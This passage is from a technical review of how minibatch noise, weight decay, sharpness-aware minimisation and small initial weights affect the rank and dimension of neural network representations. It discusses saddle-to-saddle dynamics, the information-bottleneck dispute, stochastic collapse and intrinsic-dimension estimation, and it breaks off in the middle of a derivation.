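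Andriushchenko and colleagues traced the effect in a two-layer network with three inputs and 100 ReLU units, trained to imitate a network with only three hidden units. After standard training, 19 components were needed to cover 99.99% of the variance, compared with four after training with the largest ρ. At that ρ, only ten of the 100 units were active on any training example. On a single example, the extra penalty is ρ|e| times the norm of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, and the square of that norm includes ‖h‖². Each update therefore lowers the positive inputs to the ReLUs in proportion to their size, which is close to what the 2019 argument predicts. The weights grew as ρ increased, so the mechanism was not weight decay.

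Like the penalty from minibatch noise, this penalty weakens as the error shrinks, but the experimenter can use ρ to make it much stronger than the penalty in ordinary SGD. The experiments therefore show that optimising for flatness can lower the dimension of the representations, but they don't show that SGD's noise is strong enough to do so.

In a vision transformer trained to match photographs with captions, the dimension fell as ρ increased but the number of active units did not, so silent units were not the only cause of lower dimension. The drop came mainly from the attention blocks, which combine information from different parts of the image and added fewer dimensions when ρ was larger.

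In the 18-layer classifier, moderate values of ρ lowered the test error and larger values raised it again, but the number of components kept falling as ρ increased.

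## Can gradient descent compress representations without any noise?

Sharpness-aware minimisation lowers the dimension by explicitly seeking flat minima. Full-batch gradient descent can also end with a low-dimensional representation if the weights start small enough, even though it has no minibatch noise and does not explicitly seek flat minima.

### Lazy and rich training

In lazy training, a network fits its data while its hidden representation barely changes. In rich training, the hidden weights change a lot and the representation takes on the structure of the task. Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, describe how large starting weights favour lazy training and small ones favour rich training.

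A small linear network shows why. It has 101 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and 101 hidden units. Each unit starts as a copy of one input multiplied by a, and every readout weight b starts at zero. The single output has to equal the first input. The other 100 inputs are uncorrelated with the error, so full-batch gradient descent changes only the two weights of the first unit. In very small steps and with a loss of e²/2, they follow

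rate of change of a = (1 − ab)b,  rate of change of b = (1 − ab)a

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b gives the same right-hand side, so a² and b² grow at the same rate and a² − b² never changes. Training ends when ab = 1, so the starting value of a determines everything else:

| Starting a | Final a of the first unit | Participation ratio before | Participation ratio after |
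|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0005 | 101 | 101.0 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 101 | 100.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 101 | 3.94 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 101 | 1.02 |

Training is lazy in the top row and rich in the bottom row. In every row, the 100 irrelevant units keep exactly the activity they started with. In the bottom row, the relevant unit becomes 100 times as active, which makes the others negligible by comparison. The total variance of the cloud rises from about 0.01 to 1.01, while its participation ratio falls from 101 to 1.02. The 2019 mechanism instead shrinks the irrelevant activity itself.

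### Learning one direction at a time

With several outputs, the target map has several singular values, and each one sets the pace at which the network learns its direction. Suppose the inputs are isotropic and the layers start balanced, meaning that both have the same small weight a along each direction. The product w = a² measures how much of that direction the network has learned. If the target's singular value is s, the two equations combine into

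rate of change of w = 2(s − w)w

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, give the solution for a positive s:

w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w(0) − 1)e^(−2st))

While w is small, it grows roughly in proportion to e^(2st), so the gap between stronger and weaker directions widens exponentially. The table shows training on a target with singular values of 3 and 1, plus a third direction the task does not need. w starts at 0.001 in all three directions. Because the layers are balanced, w is also the hidden variance along each direction.

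| Time | w for s = 3 | w for s = 1 | w for s = 0 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.001 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.60 |

The representation becomes nearly one-dimensional before the network adds the second direction, and the network never adds the third. The participation ratio falls and then rises, so measuring it only at times 2 and 10 would suggest that training expands the representation.

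At each stage the weights sit near a saddle, a point where the gradient vanishes although the loss still falls in some directions, so this pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) proves that the pattern does not require the weights to start in the right directions. The hidden weights start at random, with a squared size proportional to a small number ρ, and the readout starts at zero. The directions of the network's map first turn towards those of the target, while the map stays close to zero and the loss stays at its initial value. The map's singular values grow only later. As ρ approaches zero, the network at time c × ln(1/ρ) has learned exactly those target directions whose singular values exceed 1/(2c), as long as it has enough hidden units. With ρ = 10⁻⁸, a direction with singular value 3 appears at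 time 3, one with singular value 1 at time 9 and one with singular value 0.1 at time 92, all approximately.

Training time therefore limits the rank only temporarily. If the labels contain errors, the best linear fit usually has extra weak directions that reflect those errors, and with further training the network learns those directions too. Martin and colleagues point out that learning the strong directions first helps a network generalise only if those directions carry real signal.

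Depth makes the steps sharper. For a balanced network with L layers, Corlouer and colleagues give the growth rate as

rate of change of w = L(s − w)w^(2(L−1)/L)

In the example above, the second direction has grown 14-fold by the time the network has learned half of the strongest one. In a three-layer network with the same starting values, it has grown only about threefold. Arora and colleagues derived such equations in 2019 for the singular values in deep matrix factorisation, where a product of several matrices has to reproduce a partly observed one. Their equations don't require the directions to be aligned with the target at the start. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) says, in a short history of the subject, that deeper networks learn incrementally in this way without such small starting weights.

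When the data don't fully determine the map, gradient descent from small initial weights can find a map of lower rank than the flattest one. In the earlier example of a 2 × 2 map with three fixed entries, a rank-one map fitted the data, but the map with the smallest nuclear norm had rank two. Gradient descent from vanishingly small weights grows a single direction first. The loss reaches zero before the second direction has grown, so training stops at rank one.

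Proofs of this kind cover only simple networks. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still only conjectures that a two-layer linear network learns one rank at a time when the inputs are correlated. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have established saddle-to-saddle dynamics for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular datasets, but not for the whole course of training in deeper ones.

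The optimiser also matters. Some optimisers use Newton–Schulz iterations to make the singular values of an update more equal. *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank* (2026) finds that, in a quadratic two-layer network, the number of these iterations controls which rank the network reaches first. This is consistent with the explanation above, because more equal updates would take away the stronger directions' head start.

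### Compressing irrelevant inputs in a ReLU network

Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, found compression without noise in a nonlinear network. They drew p training points from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and labelled each by its first coordinate alone. Points between −0.3 and about 1.19 formed one class and points on either side formed the other, so no single flat boundary could separate them. The network had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units, and every update used the whole training set.

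Paccolat and colleagues controlled whether training was lazy or rich by multiplying the change in the network's output since initialisation by a factor α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the labels. When α is one millionth, the weights have to grow a great deal to fit them.

In the rich case, the weights from the first coordinate grew larger than those from the irrelevant coordinates by a factor proportional to √p. Early in training, every example pushes on the weights equally hard. These pushes add up along the first coordinate, but along an irrelevant coordinate they would cancel in an infinite dataset. A finite dataset of p points leaves an imbalance of about 1/√p, so the irrelevant weights also grow, but about √p times more slowly. Going from 411 to 4,640 training points should therefore strengthen the compression about 3.4 times. Simulations in five and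 ten dimensions showed the same √p scaling.

The randomness in this argument comes from the choice of training set, which stays fixed throughout training, not from minibatches. It also limits the compression, because it keeps the irrelevant weights from reaching zero. The network reaches that limit only if the starting scale α is small enough. Compression takes a time proportional to ln p, where p is the training set size, while the network starts to fit its data after a time proportional to ln(1/α), so larger training sets need smaller starting scales.

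Lazy training did not compress the irrelevant coordinates, and it needed far more data. Paccolat and colleagues predict that the test error falls as p^(−β), with

β = d/(3d − 2) for lazy training,  β = (2d − 1)/(3d − 2) for rich training

In five dimensions, ten times as much data then divides the error by about 2.4 in lazy training and 4.9 in rich training. The simulations were consistent with both exponents. As a control, the researchers compressed the irrelevant coordinates of the data by the same factor before lazy training, which then came close to the accuracy of rich training. Most of the benefit of rich training on this task therefore came from the compression. When two of three coordinates mattered and the class boundary was a cylinder, the compression again grew as √p, but the advantage was smaller, with exponents of 1/2 for rich training and 3/7 for lazy training.

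These results concern the weights, and Paccolat and colleagues did not measure the dimension of the hidden representation. If every unit responds only to the first coordinate, the hidden vectors lie on a curve, but that curve can still span several linear dimensions if the units switch on at different points. They also trained a 16-layer convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found similar signs of compression and a larger exponent for rich training. But they note that fully connected networks trained with plain gradient descent on standard image sets do not reliably do better in the rich regime.

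### Rich training can leave irrelevant activity behind

Farrell and colleagues call a representation "exclusive" only if training has removed what the task does not need. Rich training does not always do this. They report that in recurrent networks with random starting weights, training tends to make changes whose rank matches the task, but the initial random part tends to stay. The trained network therefore has more dimensions if its starting weights were larger. The 101-unit example is similar, since training can make the relevant activity outgrow the rest but cannot remove the rest.

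*Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* uses a parameter γ to continuously vary how rich the training is. The network's output is a sum over its units divided by a number that grows with γ, so a larger γ forces the hidden activity to align more closely with the readout. The researchers trained initially chaotic networks to produce one period of a two-dimensional sine wave, and all of them reached a low training error. As γ increased, the participation ratio of their activity first rose and then fell towards two, the value for a pure oscillation. The variance came from high-dimensional chaos at small γ, from the oscillation at large γ, and from both in between.

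Networks that solve the same task equally well can differ greatly in dimension, and somewhat richer training can even raise it. But the training method adds random noise to the weights and penalises their size, so these results don't test noise-free training. The theory does cover the limit in which both effects vanish, but there it describes a random sample of the networks that fit the target, not the path of ordinary gradient descent.

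### The information-bottleneck dispute

An earlier dispute over whether noise compresses representations relied on mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks with SGD on a task with 4,096 possible inputs. To estimate the information in a layer, they divided each unit's activity into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The layers gained information about the labels during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the inputs over thousands of further passes.

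The change came after about 350 passes, when the average gradient became smaller than its fluctuations between minibatches. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the period after it the diffusion phase, because the weights move almost at random. They argued that this random motion maximises the entropy of the weights as far as the training error allows, and so causes the layers to discard irrelevant details of the input.

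Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the comparison with full-batch gradient descent. Their tanh networks compressed to a similar extent with and without minibatch noise, and their ReLU networks did not compress with either method. The gradients also changed from drift to diffusion in networks that did not compress. Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the argument, since entropy over the weights measures how much the weights vary between training runs and is a poor guide to how well a single trained network distinguishes its inputs.

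They traced the compression to saturation combined with binning. For a single unit with activity tanh(wx) and a Gaussian input x of variance 1, about 9% of inputs fall into the two end bins at w = 1, and about 87% do at w = 10. As w grows further, the binned activity retains little more than the sign of x, which is one bit. Growing weights are enough to produce this effect without noise. Farrell suggested the same cause for the tanh networks that compressed at full batch in the cluster simulations.

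Later estimates weakened the claim that saturation is essential for compression. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) used estimators that adapt to the range of each layer's activity and found compression in networks with unbounded units too. The amount of compression varied widely between random initialisations and increased with a penalty on squared weights. These results still don't show that minibatch noise plays a special role.

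Saxe and colleagues also trained a linear network with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs. The information about all the inputs together did not fall, but the information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning from the relevant ones. A measure of total information can therefore miss the compression that the 2019 hypothesis is about. This run used SGD with a batch size of 5, so it does not show whether the loss of irrelevant information requires noise.

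Mutual information is a poor substitute for dimension. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain that in a noise-free network with tanh or similar units, the true mutual information between a layer and a continuous input is infinite. For a finite set of equally likely inputs, it is almost always constant, because distinct inputs keep distinct representations. With 4,096 inputs, for example, it stays at 12 bits as training changes the weights. The binned estimate does change, and Goldfeld and colleagues show that it tracks how tightly the representations cluster.

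Clustering and dimension can change independently. If 4,096 distinguishable points lie on a straight line, the representation carries 12 bits in one dimension. If the points gather into ten equally large, tight clusters, each on its own axis, a coarse measurement finds only about 3.3 bits, but the participation ratio is 9. Stretching one of two equal axes tenfold lowers the participation ratio from 2 to 1.02 without losing any information. The full-batch result of Saxe and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against the diffusion theory of 2017, but only indirect evidence about dimension.

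### What noise can still add

Noise helps compression most when a network starts with large activity that is irrelevant to the task. The rule that a² − b² stays constant extends to matrices. Martin and colleagues note that W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ does not change when a two-layer linear network follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. Suppose such a network has 200 isotropic inputs, 200 hidden units and ten outputs, and starts with the identity as W₁ and zeros as W₂. After training without noise, W₁W₁ᵀ equals the identity plus W₂ᵀW₂, which has rank at most ten. The hidden activity therefore still has variance exactly 1 along at least 190 orthogonal directions, and the representation's rank has not fallen.

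The networks in Farrell's cluster simulations also started from identity matrices, and the linear ones kept their dimensions at full batch. This agrees with the rule but isn't a clean test of it, because the simulations used RMSprop, which does not keep the difference constant.

SGD breaks the rule in a way that helps compression. In an earlier calculation for an irrelevant unit with input x, input weight w and readout weight q, each update on a single example multiplied w² − q² by 1 − η²e²x², where η is the learning rate and e is the error. In full-batch training, the factor is instead 1 − η²⟨ex⟩², where ⟨ex⟩ is the average of ex over the training set. This average is zero when the input is unrelated to the error, so the irrelevant activity stays. Minibatch noise can therefore remove activity that full-batch training would preserve, but only while errors remain.

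Noise adds little compression when training starts from small, balanced weights. In Corlouer and colleagues' model of a two-layer network without label noise, the variance of the noise along a direction is proportional to (s − w)²w², where s is the direction's strength in the target and w is its strength in the network. The variance peaks when the network has learned half of the direction and disappears when it has learned all of it. Along an unneeded direction, where s is zero and w is tiny, the noise is negligible from the start. In simulations of a six-layer network, SGD and full-batch gradient descent learned the target's five directions in the same order, but SGD took longer. The theory assumes that the layers stay balanced, so it doesn't cover the imbalance between layers that noise can reduce.

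Corlouer and colleagues also review mixed evidence on whether noise affects the solution that training reaches. Varre and colleagues (2024) found that the continuous-time version of SGD depends less on its starting weights than noise-free training does and has an additional bias toward simple solutions. Vyas and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks and transformers on fresh data at every step, and found that networks switched from high to low noise during training reached the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout.

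Farrell and colleagues directly tested the effect of extra noise by training an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of dropout. More dropout brought the representations of test images from the same class closer together, relative to those from different classes. This happened with both RMSprop and SGD with momentum, a variant that also averages past gradients. Dropout is much stronger than minibatch noise and imposes its own penalty, and the experiment measured a ratio of distances rather than the number of dimensions. Still, the results suggest that noise can remove variation that training would otherwise leave in place.

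To separate the effect of noise from that of the starting weights, an experiment would have to vary both the batch size and the starting scale under plain SGD. The theory predicts that batch size matters mainly when the irrelevant activity starts large. The experiment would also have to omit weight decay, which reduces the same difference without any noise.

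## Does SGD lower the rank of the weights, and does that need weight decay?

Weight decay and minibatch noise can both remove irrelevant activity left over from the initial weights. Most research on how the two interact measures the rank of the weight matrices. This rank is easier to analyse than the hidden representation, but it does not determine the representation's dimension.

### From the weights to the representation

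If a layer's weight matrix W has rank three, the vectors Wx span at most three dimensions across all inputs x, however wide the layer is. Applying the ReLU can raise the number of dimensions. Suppose three units receive the same number s and switch on at thresholds of 0, 1 and 2. Their weight matrix has rank one. As s rises from 0 to 3, their activities pass through (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), which span three dimensions. These activities form a bent line, so their intrinsic dimension is still 1.

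Low-rank weights in one layer also don't compress the layer below, because activity may remain along the directions that those weights ignore.

The measured rank also depends on how it is counted. Researchers often count every singular value above a small fraction of the largest, such as a thousandth. By this count, a 200 × 200 matrix with one singular value of 1 and 199 of 0.05 has full rank, but if its inputs are isotropic, its outputs have a participation ratio of only about 2.2.

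### Each update has a limited rank

In *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025) explain how minibatches and weight decay together could produce low-rank weights. For a layer with weight matrix W, let f be the layer's input on one training example and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to Wf. The gradient with respect to W is then δfᵀ. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of fᵀ, so its rank is at most one. The gradient G for a minibatch of B examples is the average of B such matrices, so its rank is at most B.

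These small contributions could still add up to a full-rank matrix over many updates. Weight decay prevents this by making old updates fade. If it adds a penalty of λ‖W‖² to the loss, each update is

new W = (1 − 2ηλ) × old W − ηG

Over n updates, weight decay multiplies the earlier weights by (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ. The rest of W is a weighted sum of the last n gradients, which has rank at most nB. Once n is large enough for the contribution of the earlier weights to be negligible, W is close to a matrix of rank at most nB.

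The proof in an earlier version, *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022), assumes that the size of W settles down during training. Late in training, W is then within a relative error ε of some matrix with rank at most

B ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ)

The table gives this bound for a relative error of 30%.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Weight decay | Updates that still matter | Bound on the rank |
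|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 1,190 | 7,100 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 1,190 | 1,190 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 11,900 | 71,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0 | all | none |

The top row uses the settings of a network that Galanti and colleagues trained with 10,000 units in each hidden layer, so the bound rules out full rank there. For a relative error of 10%, however, the bound rises to about 11,200, which exceeds the maximum possible rank of 10,000, so it rules out nothing.

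The bound is weaker still for layers that apply the same weights several times to one example. A convolutional layer applies them at many positions in an image, and an attention layer applies them to many pieces of text. dlfundamentals' *the secret low rank bias of regularized sgd* (2026) explains that each use adds another rank-one term to the gradient, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of uses.

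### What the rank experiments found

Galanti and colleagues trained fully connected, residual and convolutional networks and a small vision transformer. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all tended to lower the average rank of the weight matrices. Without weight decay, changing the batch size or learning rate had little effect on the rank.

One would expect this if weight decay has to erase the starting weights, which are random and usually have full rank. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.008, 10,000 updates shrink the starting weights to about a ten-millionth of their original size. Without weight decay, the starting weights don't shrink, and the updates are added to them.

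But the bound is too loose to explain the effect of batch size. In one comparison, Galanti and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier with a learning rate of 0.005 and weight decay of 0.006. Even at a batch size of 1, the bound for a 10% error is about 50,000, before counting the repeated use of weights in convolutions, while the largest possible rank in this network is 512.

The experiments also don't separate the effect of smaller batches from that of more updates. All the convolutional networks trained for 500 passes through the data, so those with smaller batches had more updates, each of which applied weight decay. At the settings just mentioned, weight decay over the first 60 passes through 50,000 images would shrink the starting weights to about a quarter of their size at a batch size of 128, but to about 1/77,000 of their size at a batch size of 16. Galanti and colleagues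 then lowered the learning rate, which slowed the decay. The batch-size effect could therefore come partly from the number of updates, and this explanation also predicts that the effect disappears without weight decay.

*SGD vs GD* (Xu, Galanti and colleagues, 2024) proves a result for linear regression that shows the same confound. If some directions in the input space never occur in the training data, the gradient does not change the weights along them, so only weight decay can remove those components of the weights. It does so under both SGD and full-batch gradient descent, but SGD needs fewer passes over the data because it makes more updates per pass.

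Weight decay can also favour low rank without minibatches. In a two-layer linear network, it penalises the sum of the squared entries of both weight matrices. By the identity used earlier for noise in both layers, the smallest penalty for a given input–output map is proportional to the map's nuclear norm. *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2026) studies low-rank bias in shallow ReLU networks trained by gradient descent and in deep linear networks trained by its continuous-time version, neither of which needs minibatch noise.

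The noise in SGD can still help a network reach a low-rank solution that weight decay makes available. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) analyses deep linear networks with weight decay, whose loss has minima of different ranks. SGD has some chance of jumping from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one, but no chance of jumping back.

Practical networks show a similar dependence on weight decay. *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks* reports that large singular values grew much faster than small ones in networks for images, speech and text, which lowered the effective rank. Weight decay strengthened this trend. But the usual amount of decay may be too small to lower the rank much. In the language models of *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the default value of 0.1 left the attention matrices close to full rank.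 Raising it to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrix that determines which words attend to which, but the matrix that determines what information they pass on stayed close to full rank.

Hidden representations can lose unneeded variation even when the weights do not become low-rank. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes fully connected networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. Even with no decay, the noise component of the hidden representation, roughly its variation outside the main directions, fell towards zero. Only the strongest decay tested, 0.001, made the weights low-rank and aligned them with the main directions. It also removed the noise component in earlier layers.

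### Irrelevant inputs without weight decay

Other results credit SGD itself. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, ask whether training removes the first-layer weights from inputs that do not affect the target. They analyse linear networks with squared error and assume that relevant and irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated. On average, one update multiplies an irrelevant input's weight by

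1 − ηas for full-batch gradient descent

1 − ηas − η²a²c²/(2B) for minibatch SGD

Here s is the input's mean square, c depends on the input's fourth power, and a measures how strongly the later layers respond to the hidden unit. If η = 0.01 and the other quantities are 1, minibatches increase the shrinkage by only half a percent. Both kinds of shrinkage stop if a reaches zero.

The later layers may therefore stop using an irrelevant input before the first layer does. Suppose an irrelevant input reaches its own hidden unit through weight w, and the readout uses that unit with weight q. Full-batch gradient descent in small steps brings the product wq to zero while keeping w² − q² constant, so the weight that starts smaller in magnitude goes to zero. If w starts at 1 and q at 0.5, for example, q goes to zero and w ends at 0.87, so the hidden unit stays active although the output no longer depends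 on it.

If random initial values make full-batch gradient descent equally likely to remove or keep the first-layer weights from each irrelevant input, it removes them for all ten such inputs in only about one run in 1,000. Beneventano and colleagues prove a similar limit for linear and ReLU networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. The chance of removing them all falls further with depth, because the weight that vanishes in each chain has to be the one in the first layer.

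Minibatch SGD can keep removing these weights after the network has learned the target, as long as noisy labels or an imperfect fit keep the errors from vanishing. For two-layer linear networks with a separate chain for each input, Beneventano and colleagues show that this takes at most on the order of B/η² updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. The earlier calculation for w² − q² has the same dependence on the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and the remaining factors equal to 1, the bound is about 10,000 updates for a batch size of 1 and a million for a batch size of 100.

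They also trained nonlinear networks to output the sine of the sum of the relevant inputs. The networks reached similar losses at every batch size, but smaller batches concentrated the first-layer weights more clearly on the relevant inputs. These results assume minibatch noise and no weight decay.

Weight decay is still necessary to remove some weights. In the MNIST digits, for example, the corner pixels are zero in every image, so their weights never receive a gradient and neither SGD nor full-batch gradient descent changes them. Such weights can raise the rank of the first-layer matrix but do not affect the representation of any training image. Without weight decay, a ReLU unit's weight from an irrelevant input can even grow, because the unit may be active only on examples where that input happens to correlate with the error.

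In linear networks, noise can sometimes lower the rank without weight decay. *SGD vs GD*, by Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, finds that continuous-time full-batch gradient descent preserves the initial rank of a two-layer linear network's parameters, while label noise lowers it whatever the starting weights. *On the Analysis of Trajectories of Gradient Descent* (2018) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that neither SGD nor adding noise to the gradients ever lowers the rank of the product of a linear network's weight matrices.

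Part of the disagreement may come from how the papers measure rank and what kind of noise they add. Adding independent random numbers to every entry of a rank-one matrix almost always gives it full exact rank, even if the new singular values are tiny. Label noise instead changes the weights in proportion to the existing activity and weights, so it can shrink weak directions towards zero.

### Stochastic collapse

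Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, describe how this kind of noise can trap a network in a simpler form. If a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, those weights have zero gradient, so SGD leaves them at zero. If two units in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they get identical gradients, so SGD keeps them identical.

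Both arrangements limit the dimension of the representation after the nonlinearity. For example, if 200 units form 20 groups of identical units, the representation spans at most 20 dimensions, because the units in a group have equal activity on every input.

Whether noise draws the weights towards such an arrangement depends on the loss around it. Take a single weight θ for which zero is a trap, let L be the training loss, and let D be the variance of the gradient noise multiplied by η/(2B). In a continuous-time approximation of SGD, zero attracts nearby weights if

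L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and repels them if the sum is negative. The first term is the curvature of the loss. The second is positive when the noise grows in proportion to the distance from zero. As in the earlier example of a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, proportional noise shrinks a weight over time even though its average is zero.

Enough noise can therefore hold a weight at zero even where the loss has a local maximum. Chen, Kunin and colleagues demonstrate this with the loss ¼(θ² − 1.5)², which has minima at about −1.22 and 1.22. They add noise with standard deviation ζ|θ|. Here L″(0) is −1.5 and D″(0) is ζ², so zero becomes attractive when ζ exceeds √3, or about 1.73. In their simulations, the weights gathered around the two minima when ζ was 0.1 and collapsed to zero when ζ was 2.5.

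The same process can remove whole directions from a two-layer linear network. Suppose each direction has its own label noise of variance ζ², the layers start balanced, and their directions match those of the target. Then the network never learns a direction whose strength in the data is below ηζ²/2. With η = 0.1 and ζ² = 1, the threshold is 0.05. Chen, Kunin and colleagues conjecture that, in this model, the average strength of each direction changes over time exactly as it would in noise-free training with weight decay, in the form of an L2 penalty of strength ηζ²/2.

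A direction below the threshold collapses whether it is part of the true task or an error in the training labels. This helps the network generalise if the weak directions are mostly errors, as in the simulations. Contrary to the 2019 hypothesis, it can also remove a weak direction that the task needs.

Lowering the learning rate lowers the threshold, so some of the missing directions can start to grow again. They take longer to return if long, noisy training has brought them closer to zero, so a temporary period of high noise can have a lasting effect in a training run of limited length.

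Chen, Kunin and colleagues looked for collapse in image classifiers by training a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100. They removed units with very small weights and counted units with nearly identical weights as one. Many layers contained large groups of nearly identical units. Training at a higher learning rate, or for longer at a high rate, usually reduced the number of independent units. The longer training also improved test accuracy after the rate was lowered.

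All of these image experiments used weight decay of 0.0005, which itself pulls both the weights and the differences between units towards zero. In the one-dimensional condition, it adds to L″(0) and makes collapse easier. A higher learning rate also increases the decay in each update, so the experiments do not show that noise caused the loss of units.

Batch size gives a better test because Chen, Kunin and colleagues varied it while keeping the learning rate and the number of updates fixed, so the amount of weight decay was the same in each run on a given dataset. Their theory predicts fewer independent units with smaller batches, but they found complicated changes with no clear trend. They suggest that random alterations of the images and sampling without replacement may have affected the noise.

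### Finding the directions that matter

Some theorems show that training concentrates the first-layer weights on the few input directions that determine the target. Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues prove such a result in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022). The inputs are d-dimensional Gaussians, and the target depends on only k directions, which span the principal subspace. They train the first layer of a two-layer network with weight decay, using a new example at every update.

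The gradient of the average loss with respect to the first-layer weights W has the form

(H + λI)W + DU

where the rows of U are the relevant directions, and H and D depend on the current weights. The last term changes W only within the principal subspace. The part of W outside that subspace therefore shrinks if H + λI is positive definite, which strong enough weight decay ensures.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues first show this for gradient descent on the average loss over all possible inputs, which has no sampling noise. With SGD, the noise interferes with the shrinkage. Getting within a distance proportional to ε of the subspace takes a number of updates proportional to d/ε², so halving the distance takes four times as many updates. The SGD theorem relies on weight decay to remove the irrelevant weights.

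If the weights reach the subspace exactly, the weight matrix has rank at most k, and the inputs to the hidden units span at most k dimensions, however wide the layer is. The hidden units' activities can span more dimensions because of the nonlinearity.

Without weight decay, SGD can take a very long time to find the relevant input directions. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, study plain SGD with one new example per update and no injected noise. Each update adds a multiple of the current input to a first-layer weight vector. If the average gradient is weak, these additions resemble a random walk, which spreads the weights over all the input directions. With 1,000-dimensional Gaussian inputs and one relevant direction, a random weight vector would have a typical alignment with that direction of about 0.03, where 1 is perfect.

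How long this lasts depends on the target's information exponent k*, roughly the lowest power of the relevant input that gives SGD a usable signal. For a Gaussian input z, k* is 1 for the target z, 2 for z² − 1 and 3 for z³ − 3z. Barzilai and Shamir prove that, for a broad set of networks, SGD needs at least about d^max(k* − 1, 1) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000 and k* = 3, this is about a million. For some periodic targets, the number of examples needed grows faster than any fixed power of d.

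This limit shows that minibatch noise alone does not guide the weights to the relevant directions when the average gradient carries little information about them. It is consistent with the positive result of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, who show that SGD can learn a target from a number of examples nearly proportional to d when the target steadily increases or decreases along one direction, which gives it an information exponent of 1. The limit is also consistent with the 2019 hypothesis, which concerns networks that solve their task.

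### Effective width collapse

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) proves that a very wide network can end up with far fewer distinct units. It studies two-layer ReLU networks trained with weight decay and injected Gaussian noise. The proof takes the width and training time to infinity and the step size to zero, and then reduces the injected noise towards zero. Minibatch noise averages out in this limit, so it plays no part in the result.

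The theorem applies when the distribution of trained weights converges in a suitable sense. The input weights and biases of all hidden units then lie along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, counting the case where all are on one side. Units that share a direction have proportional activity on every input, so together they add only one dimension to the representation. The result holds for any positive amount of weight decay but does not cover training without it.

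For ten points in general position on a plane, Cover's formula gives P = 46, so even an infinitely wide network has at most 91 distinct directions. But ten training points span at most ten dimensions anyway. The bound is never smaller than the number of training points, because a flat boundary can divide n different points in at least n ways, which makes the bound at least 2n − 1. The theorem therefore limits the representation's dimension on new inputs but not on the training set.

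## Do different measures of dimension tell the same story?

The rank of the weights is only an indirect measure of the hidden representation's dimension, but measuring the representation itself is also difficult. Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension of real data, so researchers estimate it from the distances between a finite number of points. Their estimates depend on the method, the number of points and the range of distances they use.

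Some studies compare the layers of a trained network, others compare one layer at different times during training, and a few compare networks trained with different amounts of noise. Only the last kind tests whether SGD noise reduces dimension.

### The two-nearest-neighbour estimate

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced the most common method, TwoNN, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are about equally dense throughout the ball of radius r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The volume of a d-dimensional ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so a ball with 1/m of the radius has 1/mᵈ of the volume. Therefore

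probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds m = 1/mᵈ

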